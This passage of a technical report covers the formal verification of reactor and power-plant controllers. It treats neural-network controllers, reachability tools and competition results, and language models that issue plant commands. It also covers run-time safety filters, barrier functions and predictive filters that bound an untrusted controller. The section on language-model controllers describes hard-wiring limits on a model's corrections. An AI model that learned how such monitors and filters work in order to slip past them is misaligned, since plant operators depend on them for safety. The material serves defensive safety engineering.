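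In a nuclear plant, the steam generator affects the heat source, whereas the exhaust heat at München Süd follows the gas turbine's output after a short delay and is unaffected by the drum. Too much cold feedwater cools the water returning to the core, which raises reactor power, and the extra heat boils more water. A model of the steam generator alone would need an assumed range of coolant temperatures, and the analyst would have to show that the reactor stays within that range. Otherwise, the model must also include neutron power, fuel and coolant temperatures, and the control rods. It could treat xenon as constant over five minutes, but not over a night of load following.

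The error set from Munich can't be used for another plant, and a nuclear operator may find it hard to build a new one. A reactor that runs steadily at full power for months produces few records of large load changes, and the licence restricts experiments. A new design has no operating records. Its designers could compare the simplified model with a detailed simulator, but this would not measure the model's error against a real plant.

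The limits in Munich are also trip limits, so the result shows that the controller doesn't cause a trip during these load changes. For a reactor, that would mean fewer demands on the protection system. The same result wouldn't show that the plant is safe after a trip, when the steam generators may still have to remove decay heat.

### Studies of fission reactors

Comparable studies of fission reactors are scarce. The closest is *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors*, by Dave and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. It studies a hypothetical 320-megawatt reactor that uses pebble fuel and is cooled by molten salt. Three conventional controllers regulate the reactor's power and the temperatures of the salt entering and leaving the core. A supervisory system limits how far the power setpoint may move.

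The supervisor uses an admissible set, made up of pairs of a plant state x and a setpoint v:

O = { (x, v) : with the setpoint held at v, the plant starting from x meets every limit at all later times }

For any one setpoint, the states in O form an invariant set. In practice, the program checks a long but finite period.

Dave and colleagues computed O from a linear model with 13 variables, chosen from 102 candidates and fitted to 22 simulated runs. The model includes estimates of three groups of the fission fragments that emit delayed neutrons, which no sensor can measure directly. The limits applied to two salt temperatures outside the primary circuit and were meant to reduce corrosion and wear. Without the supervisor, the 40 per cent power drop described earlier lowered one by about 2.2 °C and raised the other by about 6 °C. With the supervisor, the power stopped falling about 347 seconds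 into the run. The first temperature responds to power only after a delay, so it reached its minimum later and then settled close to the limit.

The researchers applied the resulting setpoints to a detailed nonlinear simulation, which stayed within the limits. This is good evidence that the linear model was accurate enough for that run, but the calculation doesn't bound the model's error. Relaxing the minimum temperature by 0.25 °C let the supervisor lower the power further, so an error of that size would matter. The equations include a term for process disturbances, which could have included an error set like the one from Munich, but the researchers tested only sensor noise. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) uses the same type of supervisor for this reactor design, with three limits and a power range of 50 to 100 per cent. In its load-following test, the supervisor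 changed a power request that would have taken an outlet temperature above its maximum.

Other studies use a reactor mainly as an example for a new mathematical method:

- *Synthesizing Switching Controllers for Hybrid Systems by Continuous Invariant Generation* (2013) has two variables, the core temperature and the fraction of a single rod that is in the core. The method looks for invariant sets that show when the controller may switch the rod's direction without letting the temperature leave its range.
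- *Formal modeling and performance evaluation for hybrid systems* (2020) adds unreliable messages to the two-rod benchmark. A command to the second rod gets through with a probability of 4 in 5. If it fails at 550 degrees, the equation for heating without rods gives 4.7 time units before the reactor shuts down at 580.
- *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) expresses the safety of a coolant system as a formula to be proved. The controller must remove a minimum amount of heat by a deadline without using too much coolant, and it can adjust the flow only at intervals.

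These models are too small to give limits for an actual reactor.

Engineers have also applied formal verification to real nuclear designs, but mostly to their logic. *A Survey on Formal Verification Approaches for Dependable Systems* (2022) describes one example, the protection system of the planned US EPR. Analysts modelled the system as a finite-state machine and checked requirements such as never getting stuck. Such checks can show that the logic works as specified when a reading passes its setpoint, but not whether the plant's physics will take the reading there.

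The number of variables alone doesn't explain why reactor studies are so rare. Elguindy also computed reachable sets for a simulated electricity grid with more than 100 state variables, by dividing the grid into parts and bounding how they affect each other. *Comparative study of controllers for supervision control and protection systems* (2021) presents a small model of the primary circuit at the Paks plant in Hungary, a pressurised-water reactor, using balances of mass, energy and neutrons. An analyst could start a Munich-style study from this model, but would still need operating records that cover the load changes in question to build the error set.

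## Can it be done when the controller is a neural network?

The controller at München Süd follows equations that its designers wrote, so the reachable-set program could use them directly. A neural network is also a set of equations, but it may have thousands of parameters, which engineers obtain by training. Several tools can now bound the reachable states of a plant under such a controller. They have worked for small networks and for plants with up to 12 state variables, usually over a few dozen commands. Analyzing a detailed reactor model over two days is far beyond what they have done so far.

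### From measurements to a command

The networks that these tools analyse are mostly feedforward networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs y₁ to y_n by weights, adds a constant, and applies an activation function φ to the total:

output = φ(w₁y₁ + … + w_n y_n + b)

The first layer takes the measurements, each later layer takes the previous layer's outputs, and the last layer gives the commands. A common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Johnson, 2018) points out that such a network has no memory. The same measurements therefore always give the same command.

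The policy from the one-temperature example, v = −0.1x with the command limited to 0.5 °C per minute either way, is a network with two ReLU neurons:

v = 0.5 − max(0, 0.1x + 0.5) + max(0, 0.1x − 0.5)

Within 5 °C of the target, the second neuron outputs zero and the command reduces to −0.1x. More than 5 °C above the target, both neurons are active and their slopes cancel, so the command stays at −0.5.

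### Bounding the output

For a safety proof, the analyst needs the range of commands the network can give over a whole region of inputs. For example, when the temperature is 0 to 8 °C above the target, the true commands run from −0.5 to 0.

**Interval propagation** passes a lower and an upper bound through each neuron in turn. The first neuron's output lies between 0.5 and 1.3 and the second's between 0 and 0.3, so the computed command lies between −0.8 and 0.3. This range is too wide because the calculation combines the first neuron's largest output with the second's smallest, although the same temperature determines both. The excess width can grow with each layer in a network with many layers.

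**Linear relaxation** encloses each neuron's output between two straight lines, so the bounds remain formulas in x. The first neuron is active over the whole region and equals 0.1x + 0.5. The second lies below 0.0375x, the line that joins its values at the two ends, and above zero. Together these give

−0.1x ≤ v ≤ −0.0625x

The upper bound on the command is now 0, which is exact, but the lower bound is still −0.8. The second neuron also lies above the line 0.1x − 0.5, and using that line instead gives the exact lower bound of −0.5. Because the choice of lines affects the bounds, some programs search for good ones. Jafarpour, Coogan and Harapanahalli (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, note that interval propagation is the special case in which every line is flat, and that the bounds tighten as the input region shrinks.

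**Branch and bound** uses that fact. The program splits the region, bounds each piece separately, and splits again wherever the bounds are too loose to give an answer. In the example, one split at 5 °C is enough, because each neuron's output is a straight line on either side. In a larger network, every ReLU neuron whose input can be positive or negative doubles the number of possible cases, so sixty such neurons allow up to about 10¹⁸. Good programs rule out most of these cases without checking each one, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

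In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) compared ways of finding every action a network could choose while driving a simulated car out of a valley. The car has only two state variables, position and speed, and the network has 150 hidden neurons and chooses among three actions. The researchers divided the possible states into 341,523 cells and checked which actions the network could choose in each. A program that uses symbolic intervals took 73 seconds, while one that solves the problem case by case took almost 16 hours. Trying 100 random states in each cell took 173 seconds but missed an action in one cell, which is an omission a safety proof can't allow.

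The bounds prove that the car always reaches the top, even with a disturbance of up to a quarter of its full acceleration command. But the number of cells limits this approach, since a plant with eight state variables would need about 10²² of them at the same average resolution.

### Closing the loop

Bounds on the network alone don't show where the plant will go, because each command changes the next measurements. Xiang and Johnson therefore alternated between the network and the plant, and many later tools do the same. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, set out the procedure for a network that receives new measurements at fixed intervals and holds its command constant in between:

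1. Bound the network's outputs over the current set of plant states.
2. Move that set forward by one control period, allowing any constant command within the bounds.
3. Store every state the plant may have passed through, and start the next period from the states at the end.

This can give a useless answer even if the network bounds are exact. By passing on only the range of commands, the program loses the link between command and temperature, as in the earlier calculation with boxes. If the temperatures reach r degrees either side of the target, the commands lie between −0.1r and 0.1r, and the fastest computed rise at temperature x is

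−0.1x + 0.1r + 0.1

which reaches zero only at x = r + 1. The bound therefore heads from r towards r + 1, and the wider set it produces allows a wider range of commands in the next period. The growth slows only when the command saturates at 0.5, and the bound ends at 6 °C. With one command a minute, the results are:

| Minutes | Bound using only the command's range (°C) | Bound keeping its link to x (°C) |
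|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 2.95 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 3.90 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 4.85 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 5.57 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 5.94 | 0.50 |

The final 6 °C is the same as the any-command bound, so including the policy in the calculation doesn't tighten the bound in the long run. Better bounds on the network's output wouldn't help, because the range of ±0.1r is already exact. The calculation leaves out which command goes with which temperature. The tutorial *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) describes methods that leave out this information and assume that the network could give its most extreme output at every state.

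Splitting the set into pieces recovers part of the link, because each piece has its own narrower range of commands. If the program divides the set again at every step into pieces 0.2 °C wide, the bound settles at 0.6 °C. That takes six pieces for one temperature, but dividing each of eight variables into six would produce about 1.7 million pieces.

### Keeping the link between command and state

A Taylor model stores a quantity as a polynomial plus an interval that covers whatever the polynomial leaves out. For the temperature policy, it might be

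v = −0.1x + e, with e between −ε and ε

The polynomial preserves the link between command and temperature, so only the leftover e acts as an extra disturbance. The temperature bound then settles at 0.5 + 5ε, or 0.6 °C if ε is 0.02. Wang and colleagues carry such models through the network layer by layer, and then from one control period to the next, so the current state remains a function of the starting state. They report tighter sets and shorter run times than six other tools on plants with up to 12 state variables. But the polynomials require much more computation as variables are added. A full cubic has 165 coefficients in 8 variables and 2,300 in 22.

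Another approach is to calculate bounds for several control periods together. *Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, 2025), a doctoral proposal, explains that these symbolic bounds reduce the wrapping effect. But each calculation must include several copies of the network and the plant, which makes it very slow over long time spans. Rober's own method limits how many steps it combines and tightens the bounds only where the proof needs it. It verified a six-variable drone model in 32 seconds, while the three methods he compared it with failed. For a three-variable ground robot, it took 9 seconds, while splitting up the starting set took 540.

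Jafarpour and colleagues use a cheaper method. They treat the lower and upper limits of every state variable as the variables of a new system, which has twice as many variables as the plant. A single simulation of this embedding system gives a box that encloses the reachable states at each moment. In the temperature example, the set can grow upwards only through states at its upper limit, so the program needs the network's command only there. With the linear bound on the network, the upper limit x̄ obeys

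dx̄/dt = −0.1x̄ − 0.1x̄ + 0.1

and settles at the correct 0.5 °C. An eight-variable plant needs a simulation with only 16 variables. The result is still a box, however, so it can suffer from the wrapping effect.

This calculation assumes that the network updates its command continuously. If it updates once a minute, the command in effect when the temperature reaches the upper limit may be based on an earlier, lower measurement, and so differ from the one the calculation uses. This timing can decide whether a controller meets its specification. In a 2026 competition between verification tools, three tools proved that a network controlling a pendulum meets its specification when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, which assumes continuous updates, found that the same network fails.

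### What the tools could do in 2026

That competition gives the best comparison available, because all the tools ran on the same computer. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, performed on 12 benchmarks. The benchmarks include cars, pendulums, aircraft and robots, but no reactor or other thermal plant. No network has more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers. Some of the results were:

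| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden neurons | Period (commands) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 100 | 5 s (50) | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3 s |
| Rotating rigid body | 6 | 192 | 3 s (30) | Three tools proved it, in 3 to 7 s |
| Drone reaching a set height | 12 | 192 | 5 s (50) | CORA 33 s, CROWN-Reach 58 min, JuliaReach failed |
| Double pendulum | 4 | not given | 1 s (20) | CROWN-Reach 67 s, JuliaReach 14 min, CORA failed |
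| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 128 | 6 s (30) | CROWN-Reach 135 s, CORA 412 s, JuliaReach failed |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 s (40) | No tool proved it for the full starting set |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | not given | 10 s (500) | CORA 227 s, for a smaller starting set |

A failure here means that the tool could neither prove the requirement nor find a violation. Simulations suggest that the drone controller works, for example, but JuliaReach's bounds were too loose to prove it until the researchers shrank the starting range of six variables to a hundredth of its width.

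The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty. Two tools handled the 12-variable drone, but every tool tried on the four-variable spacecraft failed. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to the spacecraft's safety limit, a nonlinear formula that ties the permitted speed to the distance from the docking target. Many reactor limits also involve several variables, such as the combined limit on power, pressure and coolant temperature.

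The main problem with the pole on a cart is that the network issues 50 commands a second, and the bounds can grow with each one. CORA's proof covers a starting set with 40 per cent of the intended width in each of four dimensions, which is less than 3 per cent of the intended volume.

Training made more difference than the choice of tool. For the robot, the organisers supplied a second network of the same size, trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified it in 2.3 seconds, compared with 412 for the first network, and all four tools verified it. By contrast, Rober shows a network that was trained to imitate an optimiser and steers the system very close to a limit, which leaves little room for the computed set to overestimate the reachable states. Reactor controllers trained in this way could have the same problem, since operating near a limit is often optimal.

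The 2025 competition used the same 12 benchmarks. Sasaki and colleagues found that essentially the same cases were solved a year later, although JuliaReach had become faster. Its double-pendulum proof, for instance, had taken 40 minutes in 2025.

### How far away is a reactor?

Beja-Battais and colleagues' load-following model has 14 slow variables and 8 fast ones. The optimiser that their networks imitate also takes 30 values of future power demand, so a network given the same information has 52 inputs. Networks in the competition had at most 12.

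A 48-hour run is also much longer than any of the benchmarks. With one command a minute, it contains 2,880 commands, almost six times as many as in the pole-balancing case, and even with one every ten minutes it contains 288. Between commands, the program must also follow the plant in time steps short enough to capture its fastest variables. At a tenth of a second per step, 48 hours takes about 1.7 million steps. The analyst could reduce the number of steps by treating the fast variables as always in balance with the slow ones, but would then have to bound the resulting error and add it as a disturbance.

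Splitting the starting set would not make the calculation practical. CROWN-Reach divided the drone's starting states into 1,024 pieces. Halving the range of each of the reactor's 22 variables would produce about 4.2 million pieces. Even if each took no longer than one of the drone's, the same computer would need over five months, and in fact each would take far longer.

A program could also lose the link between successive demand forecasts. If the 30 values are one minute apart, 29 of them appear again in the next minute's input, each moved forward by one place. A program that bounds all 30 independently every minute would include contradictory demand schedules, in which the forecast for a given minute changes from one input to the next.

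Weaker guarantees are also hard to obtain. Beja-Battais and colleagues write that an existing method gives statistical guarantees for networks that imitate an optimiser, but it relies on a quadratic cost function, which doesn't suit the reactor problem. According to *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (2026), which studies the same problem, statistical bounds are hard to derive because the limits are non-convex and the system mixes fast and slow dynamics.

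In Beja-Battais and colleagues' simulations, the arrangement that did best was an optimiser that starts from the network's output. This arrangement may be the hardest to verify. Rober says that existing methods can't handle a control loop that contains an optimisation-based planner, which is similar. The analyst would have to bound the optimiser's output over a whole set of states, including cases where the solver stops early or finds no solution.

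A smaller study looks feasible. The München Süd calculation had 11 state variables and covered five minutes. If a network of about 200 neurons replaced its controller and gave a command every six seconds, the problem would have 50 commands and one state variable fewer than the drone problem. This comparison is rough, because the drum's equations may be harder to bound than the drone's, but it suggests that engineers could try the method on a steam generator's water level long before they could apply it to a whole reactor.

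### Policies that keep learning

Because retraining creates a new policy, a proof stops applying at the next update if the controller continues to train while it runs.

The simplest remedy is to train a copy, verify it, and install it only if the proof succeeds. This is practical if updates are rare and the proof takes seconds or minutes. The new proof must also hold from every state the plant might be in at the changeover. Otherwise, the old policy could leave the plant in a state the new proof doesn't cover, and the switch could be unsafe even if each policy is safe from its own starting states.

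Another remedy is to prove safety for a whole range of weights. Suppose that training may change the number k in the temperature policy v = −kx to any value between 0.05 and 0.15, at any time. The weakest feedback gives the largest deviation, and the bound settles at

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.05) ≈ 0.67 °C

The 5 °C limit then holds through every update, without a new proof, as long as something outside the training process keeps k in that range. Guaranteeing a limit through updates is much harder for a real network. A network the size of the drone's has about 9,000 weights, and small changes in all of them can add up to a large change in the command. The analyst could in principle add the weights to the plant state and include the training rule in the equations of motion, but that would add thousands of state variables to a calculation that is already difficult with a few dozen.

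Engineers could also use the tools during training to favour policies that are easier to verify. Rober is developing a fast approximation for this purpose. In one example it took 0.33 seconds, compared with 31.8 seconds for a sound calculation. The approximation may leave out some reachable states, so the finished policy still needs a full proof.

### Language models that issue commands

Suppose the controller is a large language model that receives plant readings and messages as text and replies with commands. Such a model can have billions of weights, far more than the closed-loop tools can handle. Its reply also depends on everything in its input, which may include maintenance notes and earlier exchanges as well as temperatures. An analyst can describe all coolant temperatures between 570 and 580 °F with two numbers, but there is no comparable description of all the messages staff might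 write. The model also produces text one piece at a time and may choose its words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different commands.

Testing is still possible. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from falsification, which searches for an input that makes the system break its specification. Falsification can find faults in a language model's commands, but failing to find any doesn't prove that there are none.

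What engineers can verify is the equipment that receives the commands. They can treat the language model as a disturbance that may take any value its interface allows. Suppose that the temperature policy runs in separate, fixed software, and the language model can only add a correction of up to 0.2 °C per minute in either direction. The largest deviation then settles at

(0.1 + 0.2) / 0.2 = 1.5 °C

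A plant that starts within 2 °C of its target stays within that range, whatever text the model produces. The proof still holds if the model is replaced, because it relies only on the limit on the model's corrections. That limit has to be built into the fixed software or the hardware, because an instruction in the model's input can't guarantee it.

For less frequent decisions, the interface could accept only requests written in a formal language. Manganaris and colleagues describe signal temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "power stays between 49 and 51 per cent for the next six hours". A separate program could then calculate whether the plant can meet the request from its current state while staying within its limits.

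Limiting the language model to a short menu of commands isn't enough to make the controller safe. In the two-rod benchmark, a controller with only four possible actions can still force a shutdown, so the analyst has to check every sequence of commands, including their timing.

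## Can a controller be kept inside the permitted region while the plant runs?

Fixed software can hold a language model's corrections to 0.2 °C per minute, and designers can limit any other controller in the same way. They can build fixed limits into the plant or add a program that checks each command before it reaches an actuator. Fixed limits are easier to verify but restrict the controller even where there is no danger. A checking program allows more freedom but needs a model of the plant.

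### Limits built into the plant

The simplest measure is to reduce the controller's authority. In the one-temperature example, a hardware cap of 0.4 °C per minute keeps the temperature within the 5 °C limit. But the cap applies at every temperature, although only heating near the limit is dangerous. It also weakens corrections, so at 5 °C with the worst disturbance, full cooling lowers the temperature by 0.8 °C per minute instead of 0.9.

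An interlock blocks a command only under certain conditions. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a lift whose doors cannot open while it is moving. In a reactor, an interlock could block the withdrawal of a single rod at power.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States combined several such measures in its plans for the Transformational Challenge Reactor, a small helium-cooled reactor with a 3D-printed core. Cetiner and Ramuhalli (2019), in *Transformational Challenge Reactor Autonomous Control System Framework and Key Enabling Technologies*, set five requirements for its autonomous controller:

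- It is not a safety system.
- It meets the rules on separating safety equipment from other equipment.
- It performs no safety function.
- It does not interfere with any safety system.
- It does not override operators' commands.

Operators can start the reactor and bring it to full power without the autonomous controller. If the controller fails to act when something goes wrong, the design relies on the protection system to trip the reactor and start removing the remaining heat.

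The controller may act only within a "controllable domain" bounded by the protection system's trip variables. The provisional list includes the ratio of power to helium flow, the flow itself, the helium temperatures at the core's inlet and outlet, and the condition of the heat-disposal equipment. Once the protection system acts, interlocks stop the controller from interfering until the protective actions are complete. This reduces the danger that the controller will start the wrong pump or open the wrong valve after a trip.

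But a boundary based on trips lies outside the permitted region. In a pressurised-water reactor, for example, a controller could insert rods below their insertion limit without causing a trip, so these interlocks would not stop it. Cetiner and Ramuhalli also require the design to operate within its technical specifications, so the control system's own logic would have to keep it within them.

### A supervisor with a fixed list of states

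The Oak Ridge control system has three layers. At the bottom, conventional feedback loops hold power and temperatures at their targets. Above them, a finite state machine handles changes of mode, such as start-up and shutdown. A finite state machine is a program that is always in one of a fixed list of states and changes state only when certain events occur. The top layer is for planning algorithms, which the designers had not yet chosen.

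Cetiner and Ramuhalli preferred a state machine for the middle layer because industry already uses state machines and the mathematics for checking them is well developed. A state machine can also run on a chip with no operating system, and some of these chips cannot be reprogrammed, which makes them harder to attack.

A textbook example of a pump, a valve and their controller illustrates the method. The pump is on or off, and the valve is open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed. The controller cycles through four steps: open the valve, start the pump, stop the pump and close the valve. That makes 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 combinations, but the system can reach only 12 of them. The controller's last command determines whether the pump is running and where the valve should be. For each of the four commands, the valve is either in that position, stuck open or stuck closed.

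An analyst can check all 12 states. The controller always opens the valve before starting the pump, so the pump can run against a closed valve only if the valve is stuck. The sensors measure only pressure and flow, and their readings are the same in all nine states where the pump is off. The controller therefore can't detect a stuck valve until it starts the pump and the sensors show pressure without flow.

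A supervisor prevents bad sequences by disabling events, such as starting the pump, whenever they could lead to an unwanted state, but it cannot disable a fault. So in this example, the designer would have to show that the pump can run against a closed valve long enough to reveal the problem.

Analysts also check for deadlock, where no further event is possible, and livelock, where the system is stuck cycling through the same states. These checks become harder as the system grows. Ten independent units like this one would have 12¹⁰ combined states, or about 62 billion. The list of states leaves out continuous quantities such as temperatures, pressures and xenon levels.

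### How a safety filter works

A safety filter takes these quantities into account. At each control step:

1. The controller proposes a command.
2. The filter estimates the plant's current state and tests whether the plant can still be kept within its limits if the command goes ahead.
3. If the command passes, the filter sends it on unchanged. Otherwise, it sends a fixed fallback command or the nearest command that passes.

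The test has to account for more than the present readings. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but it can't stop in time. Similarly, a reactor that has just returned to full power at its xenon peak can be within its limits but unable to stay there.

The filter's test doesn't depend on how the controller chose its command, so engineers don't have to verify the filter again each time they retrain the controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system of this kind on the F-16 fighter, where the controller is a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn, and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

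### Checking against the backward reachable set

For one kind of filter, engineers compute in advance the set of all states from which no command can keep the plant within its limits. While the plant is away from the edge of this set, the filter passes every command. At the edge, it applies the command that best preserves the remaining margin. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues call this filter "least restrictive" because it intervenes only at the last moment.

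In the one-temperature example, a correction that acts at once is effective even at 5 °C, so the filter can pass every command until the deviation reaches that limit. Suppose instead that a correction takes 2 minutes to act, as it might if new boron had to travel to the core. During that time, the plant keeps responding to earlier commands, and in the worst case these are for full heating and the disturbance adds to it. By the earlier formula for that case, the deviation can rise from 6 − e^(0.2), or about 4.78 °C, to 5 °C in 2 minutes, so the filter must order full cooling at 4.78 °C to hold the limit. In this worst case, the deviation reaches 5 °C just as the cooling takes effect, then falls by 0.9 °C per minute at first. If the filter checks only once a minute, it may detect the crossing up to a minute late, so it must step in at 4.65 °C.

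A filter that stores its recent commands can often wait longer. If the commands still in transit call for neither heating nor cooling, the temperature will fall even from 5 °C. But the plant state must then include the commands in transit, which adds variables to the calculation.

Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, consider the grid method described earlier impractical for systems with more than six variables. They instead trained neural networks to approximate the set and tested this method on systems with up to 40 variables. They corrected the networks' errors with a statistical procedure, so the safety guarantee is probabilistic.

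### Control barrier functions

A filter that waits until the last moment and then applies full correction can be hard on equipment. A control barrier function limits how fast the plant may approach the boundary, so the filter can step in gradually. The function h(x) is positive inside the chosen safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside, which is the opposite sign from the barrier certificates described earlier. A command passes if

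∇h · f(x, u, d) ≥ −α h(x)

for every allowed disturbance. The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. On the boundary, h is zero and may not fall at all.

If the proposed command u_des fails the test, the filter finds the nearest command that passes:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over u in U, subject to ∇h · f(x, u, d) ≥ −α h(x)

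When the command enters the plant's equations linearly, this is a small quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly and reliably.

For the upper limit in the temperature example, with no delay, h = 5 − x. With the worst disturbance, the inequality becomes

v ≤ 0.1x − 0.1 + α(5 − x)

If α is 0.5 per minute, the right side is 2.4 − 0.4x. The filter does not change any command up to 4.75 °C. At 4.9 °C it cuts a command of 0.5 °C per minute to 0.44, and at 5 °C to 0.4, which is just low enough to stop the rise. If α is 0.1, the right side is 0.4 at every temperature, and the filter does what the hardware cap did. A larger α lets the controller use its full authority closer to the limit, but the filter must then cut the command more sharply.

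The method works only if, at every state in the safe set, at least one allowed command satisfies the inequality. *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (2025) calls these filters simple to implement but says a suitable h is generally hard to find. *Control Barrier Corridors* (2026) describes finding a single function for a complex system as a known challenge.

An obvious choice of h can fail. In an example from *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, the command sets an object's acceleration, but the limit is on its position. The command has no immediate effect on how fast the position changes, so if the inequality fails, even unlimited acceleration cannot make it hold. A reactor controller that commands rod speed has the same problem with a temperature limit, because rod speed changes reactivity over time, reactivity changes power, and power changes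 temperature. The function h has to include the quantities between the command and the quantity being limited. For example, if a vehicle can brake at up to 1 metre per second squared, h must require its speed to stay below √(2D) metres per second when it is D metres from an obstacle.

When commands change only at fixed intervals, the filter has to test where the plant will be at the next step. He, Shi and colleagues (2026) say in *State-Action Control Barrier Functions* that the resulting optimisation is usually too complex to solve reliably in real time. They train a function of both the state and the command, in a form that keeps the optimisation small. Errors in the learned function can leave the filter with no acceptable command at some later step, so they build a margin into the function during training. Their guarantee holds if the error is small enough. They tested the method on a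 simulated pendulum between elastic walls.

### Predictive filters

A predictive filter doesn't need a description of the whole safe set. At each step, it searches for a plan of N future commands that begins as close as possible to the proposed one:

minimise ‖u_des − u₀‖, subject to

- x₀ is the plant's current state
- x_(i+1) = F(x_i, u_i), where F is a model of one control step
- every planned state is within the limits, and every command is in U
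- x_N lies in S_f, a known set in which the plant can be kept indefinitely

S_f is invariant under a simple backup policy, meaning that the policy keeps the plant in S_f once it is there. The filter sends the controller's command if an acceptable plan can begin with it, and otherwise sends the first command of the closest acceptable plan. Because the filter plans again at each step, the plant may never enter S_f, but it must always be able to reach it.

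The final condition gives the filter recursive feasibility, meaning that if it can find an acceptable plan now, it can also find one at the next step. Suppose that at 10:00 the filter has a plan lasting until 10:30, with one command a minute. It sends the first command. At 10:01, the other 29 commands still lead to S_f by 10:30. Some allowed command will keep the plant in S_f for another minute, and adding it gives a complete plan until 10:31. The same argument applies at every later step, provided the plant behaves as the model predicts.

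Without the final set, a plan could end in a state that is within the limits but has no safe continuation. In the earlier xenon example, the coolant reached its temperature limit about nine minutes after the return to full power, and new boron took ten minutes to arrive. A filter with a five-minute horizon would have allowed the return to full power. It would have found acceptable plans for about four more minutes, and then none. If each plan also had to end in S_f, the filter would have blocked the power increase.

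The two-minute delay in the temperature example shows the same effect. A filter that looked only one minute ahead would allow full heating until the deviation reached 4.89 °C. Two more minutes of heating would already be on the way, so the deviation could reach about 5.1 °C.

Any steady state within the limits can serve as S_f, but xenon in a reactor takes about two days to settle after a change of power. A plan that had to end in a steady state would need about 2,880 steps at one command a minute. Engineers can shorten the plan by computing in advance a larger invariant set that includes states where xenon is still changing, as long as the rods and boron can offset the change.

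A disturbance or an error in the model can still push the plant into a state where the filter can't find a plan. Wabersich and colleagues suggest letting the filter's plan exceed the limits in that case, with a high penalty so that the filter searches for the smallest violation. The plant then receives a command, but its return to safety isn't guaranteed. If the plant is still on its predicted course and the solver is just too slow, the filter can keep using its previous plan.

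Wabersich and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated pendulum, with a controller that commanded full torque in alternating directions for six seconds. All the filters kept the pendulum within its limits. A simple filter that switched to a fixed backup policy had a small safe set and made the torque jump back and forth. Using the backward reachable set, which took about a minute to compute on a laptop, enlarged the safe set and reduced the switching. The barrier filter gave smooth commands but had a smaller safe set than the reachability filter. A predictive filter that planned 20 steps ahead changed the controller's commands least, while one that planned two steps ahead changed them most. The longer plans took several orders of magnitude more computation at each step than the other methods. A pendulum has only two state variables, so the methods might rank differently on a reactor.

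### The costs of filtering

A filter can stop a controller from doing its job. If it blocks a power increase, even a safe one, the plant may fail to meet grid demand. In the pendulum comparison, an ideal filter that knew all the controller's future commands had to override them only during about the first two seconds. A real filter rarely has that information, so it may intervene more often than necessary.

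Frequent switching can also wear out equipment. Suppose that, in the temperature example with no delay, the controller keeps demanding full heating and the disturbance adds to it. If the filter applies full cooling for one second each time the deviation reaches 5 °C, the heating brings it back about nine seconds later, so the actuator cycles about 360 times an hour. If the filter continues cooling until the deviation falls to 4 °C, the actuator cycles only about seven times an hour, but the controller loses control for over a minute each time. The barrier filter avoids the switching by settling at a steady 0.4 °C per minute.

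In *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024), Schneeberger, Mastellone and Dörfler designed a safety filter that stays inactive throughout a chosen normal operating region, so the existing controller performs there as before. They tested it on an electrical power converter. For a reactor, such a design would let engineers keep a controller they already trust and use the filter only for unusual states.

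The filter software also needs qualification, meaning evidence that it is fit for its task, because a fault could make it pass a dangerous command or replace a good one. Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to verify it. In one, engineers thoroughly verify the monitor, the switch and the backup policy. In the other, they leave the backup policy unverified, but the filter simulates the policy's result at each step and always keeps the last plan found safe. This reduces the work on the backup policy, but engineers still have to trust the simulation.

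A filter must also respond safely to its own failures. The F-16 system does not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed, which leaves the pilot in control. In a reactor without operators, the same response would leave the controller running unchecked. The designer would have to provide a fallback, such as a simple verified controller or a trip.

The best fallback for a reactor is not obvious. A ground vehicle can often stop in a safe place, but a reactor still produces heat after it shuts down. Lowering the power can worsen the xenon problem, and lowering turbine demand warms the coolant. Designers could give the filter a series of fallbacks, such as holding the rods still, adding boron and reducing power, with a trip as the last resort. If S_f includes the shut-down plant, the filter can pass almost any command after which a trip would still work. The filter then protects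 the fuel but no longer keeps the plant running inside the permitted region.

If the fallback is a trip, each false alarm places an extra demand on the shutdown and cooling equipment. A filter that checks one command a minute makes about 526,000 decisions a year. One false alarm in every 100,000 decisions would cause about five unnecessary trips a year. For a reactor that otherwise tripped once a year, the illustrative failure rates used earlier imply that expected serious failures would rise from 0.00003 to about 0.00019 a year.

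### The filter and the protection system

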